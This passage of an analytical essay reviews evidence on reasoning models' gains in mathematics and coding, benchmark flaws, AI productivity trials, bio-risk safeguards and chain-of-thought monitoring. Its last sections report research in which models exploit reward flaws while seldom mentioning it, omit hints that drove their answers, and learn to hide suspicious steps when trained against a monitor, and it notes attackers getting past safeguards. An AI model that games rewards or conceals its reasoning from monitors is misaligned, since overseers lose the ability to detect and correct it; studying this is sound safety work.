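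| Test | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, problems not used in training | 10.2% | 25.1% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| MATH-500 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The score on MATH-500 rises by about 63 points from the base model's single attempt to the trained model's 256 attempts. If the training is counted first, it accounts for 40 of those points and the extra attempts for 23. If the extra attempts are counted first, they account for 62 and the training for 1. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two causes partly substitute for each other, so any claim that one of them "primarily" drove the gain depends on which is counted first.

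Reinforcement learning is still useful despite the results in the table. Without a reliable checker, the trained model's 74.4% in one attempt is far better than the base model's 96.2% in 256 attempts.

### What the base model could already do

Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

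A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model's expected score is about 96%, while the trained model's is only 50%.

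Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than teaching them new ones. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its answers beat its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because it had learned methods from R1 that it would not have found alone.

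Much of the improvement from longer training seems to come from familiarity with the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the problems it was training on, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on other problems from the same collection. With 256 attempts, its score on those other problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

The claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones when given many attempts is too strong even for the researchers' own data. They tried six reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-7B. With 256 attempts, all six trained versions did slightly better than the base model on MATH-500, and three did slightly better on the new Omni-MATH problems. A fairer claim is that ordinary reinforcement learning barely changes which problems a model can solve with many attempts. The researchers also found that the base model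 was likely to produce the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. They leave open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale would do better.

### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

When a model gets many attempts at a mathematics problem, it can reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found a valid chain for five of six problems for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and for four of six for the trained model. This shows that the base model wasn't just guessing, but the sample is very small.

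Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. The lead was especially clear on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, which the base model could solve within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

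There were too many chains to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an AI judge with 8 billion parameters. They ran it on each chain several times and checked some of its hardest decisions themselves. But the judge was trained on R1's outputs, so it may be biased toward reasoning in the style of models trained like R1. With that caveat, the result is good evidence that trained models reason more soundly on hard problems than the original measure suggests.

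Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. As long as α is greater than β, sound chains earn more on average. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, α is 90% and β is 10%. The average reward is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

and its standard deviation is about 0.44. By the formula DeepSeek used, sound chains have an average advantage of about (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or +1.5, and unsound ones about −0.4. Training therefore makes sound chains more common, even though nobody checks them.

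This argument holds only if the model produces some sound chains at the start, so it does not refute the view that the ability comes from the base model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it also guarantees nothing about problems outside the training set. By the end of their training run, the model answered most easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

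Later work mostly supports a middle position. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 points. They then tried a method that targets problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models.

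The limit that Yue and colleagues found can therefore be overcome, but doing so involved a teacher, which fits their finding on distillation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports them. It reports that reinforcement learning changes what models output but not how they internally represent errors in arithmetic. Wen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from two 2025 studies. One reported a statistically significant gain from reinforcement learning even at 1,024 attempts, and the other found new patterns of reasoning after unusually long training.

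### Long puzzles and impossible ones

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) of Apple asked in *The Illusion of Thinking* whether reasoning models' gains came from exposure to benchmark problems, inference compute or reinforcement learning. Their best-known result is that the models could not solve problems above a certain complexity, even with enough computing power. Bengio and colleagues begin their paragraph on doubts about the models' reasoning with this result.

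Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, using the same number of tokens for each version. On MATH-500, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions did about equally well when allowed several attempts. The reasoning versions were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The widening gap could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that fewer of the newer problems had leaked into training data. They point out that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models did worse, which suggests leakage.

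Neither pair isolates the effect of reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model run in two ways, so that comparison tests different ways of using inference compute. DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on the outputs of an early R1-type model, so V3 already had some of R1's skill. The comparisons probably understate what reasoning training adds.

Shojaee and colleagues then tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty,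 the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Critics soon found a serious mistake in the River Crossing test, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some of the set-ups were impossible.

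Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. Models had to list every move, at about 10 tokens each, so the limit of 64,000 tokens rules out solutions for more than 12 disks. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, which take 511 moves and about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and argues that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". He also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. But he ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

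A small error rate per move could explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks without a mistake 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks only 0.6% of the time. On a chart, its performance would seem to collapse even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. This would also help explain why models did no better when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the correct procedure, since they would still make occasional errors while following it.

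The study is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable on tasks that required hundreds of exact steps. It does not show that the models were only matching patterns, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a possible interpretation. Bengio and colleagues should have mentioned the impossible puzzles, since Lawsen's comment came out four months before the update.

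### How well the causal claim holds

Reasoning training clearly mattered. It more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, with one attempt per problem both before and after the training. The evidence on inference compute is also strong for repeated attempts, but for the Olympiad systems it consists mostly of remarks by the companies' staff.

The claim's contrast with larger models is weak. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek's V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Other researchers used a similar approach to get Qwen2.5-32B to about 50%, and Wen and colleagues reached about 44% when they tried to reproduce that result. The training also differed in other ways, so size cannot explain the whole gap. But the base model probably contributed to it, especially if reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do.

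Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the gains of the leading models of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues come closest. They found that GPQA Diamond scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. That would mean higher spending caused roughly half of the progress, but their measure of spending covers both bigger models and longer answers. The update's best-supported wording is therefore "in significant part", from the main text, and the summary's "as opposed to developers building larger models" goes too far.

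The difference matters for forecasts. In their essay, Bengio and colleagues take the gains as a sign that other clever techniques remain to be found and that AI is more likely to keep improving than to plateau. A single successful technique is weak evidence for this, because it could also have produced a one-time jump. If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, progress would slow once models reached the limits of their base models, unless developers also kept improving the base models.

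### Mathematics in 2026

Progress in mathematics continued. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

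The two scores are not strictly comparable, because errors in the answer key lower scores. But the errors cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable as written, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above 5%. The scores do not show what caused the rise, because OpenAI could have changed the base model, the training and the inference compute at the same time.

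Contest problems and benchmarks are still a long way from research. After the Olympiad, Wei told Sequoia Capital that an IMO problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half, while a research problem might take 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, which have occupied mathematicians for decades, were "still very far away".

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of those problems. The Next Web reported that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean. If a proof passes Lean's check, its steps are almost certainly valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims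 until specialists review them.

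## The coding results of 2025 and their limits

Programming suits the same kind of training as mathematics, because a computer can check many of the answers. The first Key Update tracks progress with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It reports that the best models solved almost none of the problems at the beginning of 2024, about 40% in late 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025.

These figures come from Epoch AI and are lower than the ones developers announce. OpenAI had claimed 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, which is higher than the best score the update gives for half a year later. The figure for early 2024 is also uncertain. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified only in August 2024, so "almost 0%" must describe either older models tested afterwards or scores on the original SWE-bench.

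The second edition keeps the benchmark in a chart but describes progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Most experts agreed that AI could write and debug code for "narrow, well-defined software tasks" but could not carry out projects of several days on its own. Bengio and colleagues are more careful here than in the update about what AI can do, but no less confident in crediting inference-time scaling with particularly large gains in software engineering.

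### From a reported fault to a score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. Each problem is a fault that programmers have already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to fix the fault without seeing the tests that decide whether it succeeds.

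One of the problems comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had reported that its login function searched the database even when it had no username to search for. The programmers fixed this with two new lines, marked here with plus signs in a plain-English version of the function:

```
  if there is no username:
      look for one under another name, such as "email"
+ if there is still no username, or no password:
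+     stop here
  search the database for the user
```

Every problem has tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the fault. For Django, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix, check that the model has not broken anything else.

Suppose a model puts the two new lines at the top of the function instead. The useless search is gone, so the first test passes. But on a site where people log in with an email address, the function now stops before it looks for the email, and nobody can log in. A regression test that logs in by email would catch this mistake. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

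The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many vague issue reports and unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the rise from 40% to 60% is about 100 more problems solved.

### Reasoning, scaffolding and repeated attempts

Neither the update nor the second edition tests the causal claim on code. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues show that one model, s1, answers more questions correctly when it can use more compute, but the questions come from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. In their benchmark chart, the jump they point out for reasoning systems is on MATH.

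The dates give reason to doubt that reasoning training caused most of the progress in coding. By the update's figures, about two thirds of the rise since the beginning of 2024 had happened by the end of that year, when reasoning models were a few months old. The January 2025 edition also reported a doubling between April and August 2024, which reasoning models cannot explain because it came before even an early version of o1.

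Better base models and better scaffolding can probably explain the coding gains of 2025. Unlike a mathematics problem, Django's code is too large to fit into one message. Scaffolding lets a model search the code for, say, the login function, open the right file, make a change, run the existing tests, read the error message and try again. These steps take many more tokens, so better scaffolding usually comes with more inference compute. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare scaffolds that use the same number of tokens.

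Brown and colleagues isolated the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite by keeping the model and scaffolding fixed. The model was not a reasoning model, yet it solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. At that rate, 16 times as many attempts would add 20 points, as much as the update reports for the whole field between late 2024 and mid-2025.

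With one attempt per problem in the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models, scored 16 points less using the researchers' scaffolding than the best system at the time did with one attempt. Much of that gap probably came from better scaffolding, though the best system may also have used a different model.

The 56% score overstates how useful repeated attempts are in practice, because it relies on the hidden tests to pick out a working fix. When someone reports a new bug, those tests don't exist yet, so the developer or the model has to write their own, and a flawed test can lead them to choose a fix that doesn't work.

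Reasoning training probably contributed to the coding gains of 2025, since developers can reward a model for writing code that passes tests, and SWE-bench scores models the same way. But how much it contributed is unknown, as it is in mathematics.

### Code that passes and code that people can use

Bengio and colleagues warn in both reports that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap" in the second edition. Their best evidence on coding is a study in which an agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. SWE-bench cannot detect such problems, because its tests check only what the code does. A fix for Django's login function could pass every test and still be too confusing for the next programmer to maintain.

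The other evidence in the update is weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated code ran at least three times slower than human-written code and used far more memory. The study dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2025. They also cite LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to avoid problems that models have seen in training. Without external tools, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. In another study, agents attempted 175 tasks at a simulated software company. The best agents finished 30% of them, but the tasks included finding information and writing emails, so the result is partly about office work.

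Many developers used AI tools in 2025, and many mistrusted them. In a survey that year by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, while 47% of respondents somewhat or highly mistrusted them. These findings are compatible because a tool can save time even if its user has to check everything it produces. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI tools do save time.

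The update cites two studies with opposite results. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, companies gave a random selection of their developers a tool that suggests how to complete the code they are writing. Across three experiments with 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. The number of tasks is also an imperfect measure, since a developer can raise it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

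### Nineteen per cent slower

The other experiment avoids this problem by measuring how long developers take to complete tasks chosen in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, which had tested o1 on practical tasks. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

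The developers listed real tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, it was mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues define the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

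Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, so a task that takes two hours without it would take about 2 hours 23 minutes. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, which would bring the two hours down to 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

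The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that. They looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help.

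In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI slowed experienced programmers on "complex coding tasks". This is slightly misleading, because the developers described the tasks as standard and fairly short. The work was complex because of the surrounding code. The trial is good evidence about experts working on large projects they knew well in early 2025, but Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to other settings or later models. It also shows that developers' estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong.

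METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February, after the second edition's cut-off. A negative number means that developers were faster with AI.

| Developers | Start of experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
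| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are compatible with no effect, but METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

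METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. That seems right. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests they valued it, though the first trial is a reason not to treat their enthusiasm as a measure of how much faster they worked.

Two other METR studies have different weaknesses. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code. An AI judge's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI suggested that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times faster on those tasks. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound. One reason for caution is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an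 interactive dashboard in minutes, for example, but that doesn't save days of work if they would never have built it by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in a survey about the value of their work instead of its speed.

### More code but fewer extra releases

Field data from 2026 can help explain why faster coding does not always lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured their coding activity by commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

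But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, while total usage did not rise. Commits are an even weaker measure of productivity than completed tasks. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish.

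Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, if both are equally important, is

output = (½ × AI<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Both inputs start at 1. If the AI input rises by 180% to 2.8 while people do the same amount of work, output rises by 24%. If the AI input rises to 100, output still rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found for releases.

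Code review is one of these bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate" for its developers. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer grew 1.8 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and its reviewers did not get faster.

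The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, and the number of changes per developer that it later reversed grew only 1.4 times. This is mildly reassuring, but acceptance rates are poor evidence of quality because fewer human reviewers may notice fewer mistakes.

AI-written changes also took 22% longer from start to acceptance than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than humans', and gives as one possible reason that agents' changes are smaller and more focused. If so, the two results are compatible, because agents' changes could be accepted faster on average but still take longer than comparable human changes.

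### What OpenAI found in the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, the month the second edition came out, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the small gain. It audited the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

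In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem involves a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", but its description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests were too broad. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three. The other seven had other defects.

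OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for o3, where bad tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve them fairly, a perfect model would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. It used GPT-5 to question three other models over up to 15 turns to test for this. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

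OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled the Django fix from part of the problem description. OpenAI describes the model's answer as the exact original fix, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines at the top of the function, where they would break logins by email. The answer still suggests that the model had seen the fix, because it included the check for a missing password, which the prompt didn't mention. A good programmer might have added that check anyway, so the Gemini example is stronger evidence.

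GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge. These account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had seen, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaks.

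The audit casts less doubt on the update's figures than on later ones. Unfair tests lower the scores of old and new models alike, so they cannot explain a rise. o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, or 72.4% of the benchmark, so a model could reach just over 60% without solving any of the problems with faulty tests.

Leaked solutions are a bigger concern, since newer models may have seen more of them. Bengio and colleagues had warned about this in the update, citing an analysis in which models' output matched up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar coding benchmarks. Some of the 20-point gain between late 2024 and mid-2025 may therefore be due to memorized solutions, but no one has measured how much.

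Evidence besides SWE-bench also suggests that AI got better at coding in 2025. METR's measurements of task length, which use other problems, show rapid improvement. Ten developers took part in both of METR's experiments, and AI seems to have slowed them down in the first and sped them up in the second, although the second result is unreliable. Coding activity on GitHub increased with each new generation of tools. The update was therefore very likely right that AI was getting better at coding, but its scores are a poor guide to the size of the improvement and an even poorer guide to how much more software people would finish.

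## What step-by-step reasoning meant for risk and oversight

A model that can work through a long technical problem can also help someone with a harmful purpose. In his note on o3, Bengio pointed out that earlier advances in science and programming had already produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks. The January 2025 edition records one such case, in which OpenAI raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium" with o1.

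*OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's safety tests, explains why o1 was rated "medium" when GPT-4o had been rated "low". "Medium" was the second of four levels, and OpenAI's rules still allowed release at that level. The tests suggested that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI did not think o1 would enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

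Step-by-step reasoning may explain why OpenAI's first reasoning model received a higher rating than GPT-4o, since working in steps seems to help with tasks like planning a long procedure. But, as with the mathematics scores, other differences in training could also explain the change.

### What three developers could not rule out

By the middle of 2025, the main worry had moved from experts to novices. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that three developers added stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution:

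| Developer | Model | What the developer concluded | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Tests did not show that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but further tests might | More security against theft of the model, and limits on its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | No definitive evidence that the models could help novices create biological weapons, but no way to exclude it | More security, and safeguards against misuse |
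| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model knew enough about such weapons to count as an early warning | Extra safeguards on release |

The second Key Update says that tests at all three companies could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. That describes Anthropic and OpenAI well, but Google DeepMind's conclusion was slightly different because it reported finding a warning sign.

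"Could not rule out" is a weak statement, and it is almost unavoidable when studies are small. Suppose a company asks 30 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 10%, this would still happen about 4% of the time. The company could therefore rule out a success rate well above 10%, but not one of 5%, which might be far too high if the model has many users.

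There was stronger evidence about what the models could do than about what people could do with them. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3 did better than 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a study in which models without safeguards gave people substantially more help than internet access alone with harmless stand-ins for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models.

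The study with the positive result comes from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 4, so independent researchers need to replicate it. Stand-in tasks also leave out obstacles such as obtaining controlled materials. Researchers have few alternatives to these tasks, because a realistic experiment could break national law or an international treaty, and its results could be dangerous to publish.

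The reports differ on how much reasoning had to do with these decisions. The first Key Update attributes the safeguards to better problem-solving, longer independent operation and better use of tools. The second edition attributes them to improved performance related to scientific knowledge. It also specifies that OpenAI applied its safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking, the model's reasoning version, which gives some support to the first explanation.

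Both explanations are probably partly right. Knowing a fact about a virus and working out why an experiment failed are different skills, and the virology test requires both. A developer could separate the two by giving the same biological tests to one model with and without long chains of thought. None of the reports cites such a comparison.

The precaution was reasonable. A company that adds a filter too early loses some legitimate users, but it can relax the filter later, whereas it cannot undo an attack. However, the companies adopted the safeguards because they did not know how dangerous the models were, so the safeguards are poor evidence of that danger.

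### Several imperfect safeguards

The second Key Update is about safeguards and risk management. Its main theme is "defence-in-depth", which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both what users type and what the model writes, and watch for misuse after release.

If each of three safeguards misses 20% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, all three together miss

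0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. If they all miss the same requests, the total stays at 20%. The true figure depends on how much the failures overlap, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed with each safeguard in mind got past several of them.

According to the reports, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards are succeeding less often in developers' own tests, but skilled attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success to produce that result.

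By then, at least 12 companies had also published policies on how they would test and control their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Bengio and colleagues note that many of these measures are voluntary and that the policies often fail to connect a model's abilities to the harm they might cause. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has responded strongly enough to results like those in the table.

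Developers can monitor a system at several points, including the hardware it runs on, the user's request, the activity inside the network and the final output. Reasoning models added another, because they write down intermediate steps that a person or a program can read.

### A written record of the reasoning

Suppose a model has access to a folder of files and has to solve the pencil problem. It answers 57. A program that checks only the answer marks it as right. If the chain of thought includes the line "the file with the answers gives 57", a reader knows that the model copied the answer instead of calculating it. A second model can look for such lines in millions of chains, far more than people could read.

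Bengio and colleagues became more confident over four months in monitoring models' intermediate reasoning steps. In October 2025, they wrote only that these steps "could potentially reveal concerning behaviours", and they called the method's reliability an open question. In the second edition, they describe monitoring these steps as an effective way to understand how models reason and to spot flaws, but add that monitors can be unreliable.

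One problem is that training also shapes the chain of thought. The second Key Update warns against giving a model feedback based on what its chain contains, because the model may then leave out suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted output.

If a developer penalises every chain that mentions the file with the answers, the model can avoid the penalty by doing the arithmetic or by copying the answer without mentioning the file. Reinforcement learning makes both more likely, because the penalty depends only on the chain's text. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, but the developer can't tell from this whether the model is copying less often.

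Developers can use the chain of thought to discover bad behaviour, but if they train directly against what they find there, they may make the chain less reliable for detecting such behaviour.

### How often models mentioned a hint

Even without such training, a chain may omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains are faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite in the first Key Update.

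The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint about the answer. Some of the six types of hint were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and that the correct answer was A.

The researchers then looked at cases where the model gave a different answer to the plain question but switched to the hinted answer when it saw the hint. In those cases, the hint had very probably caused the switch. They measured

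faithfulness = switched answers whose chain mentions using the hint / all switched answers

and adjusted the result for switches that would have happened by chance. For example, if a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, its faithfulness before the adjustment is 25%.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all six types of hint | 25% | 39% |
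| Hint about unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Both reasoning models therefore left out the hint more often than they mentioned it, though they mentioned it more often than the non-reasoning models in the experiment did. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

The chains were also less faithful on harder questions. Faithfulness was lower on GPQA than on MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge, by 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% for R1. This is discouraging because people most need help checking an answer when the question is hard.

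Chen and colleagues next tested whether more reinforcement learning would make Claude's written reasoning more faithful. They rewarded Claude for correct answers on difficult tasks, expecting that if it relied more on its written steps, it would describe its reasoning more fully. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained models in artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring let a wrong answer earn the full reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions. In most of the settings, they mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought, so a developer who relied on those chains would have missed almost all of the cases.

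These results matter most for how to interpret a chain that looks clean. Suppose a model uses a forbidden hint in 20% of its answers, and the chain mentions it in a quarter of those cases. If a reader sees no mention, the chance that the model used the hint is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

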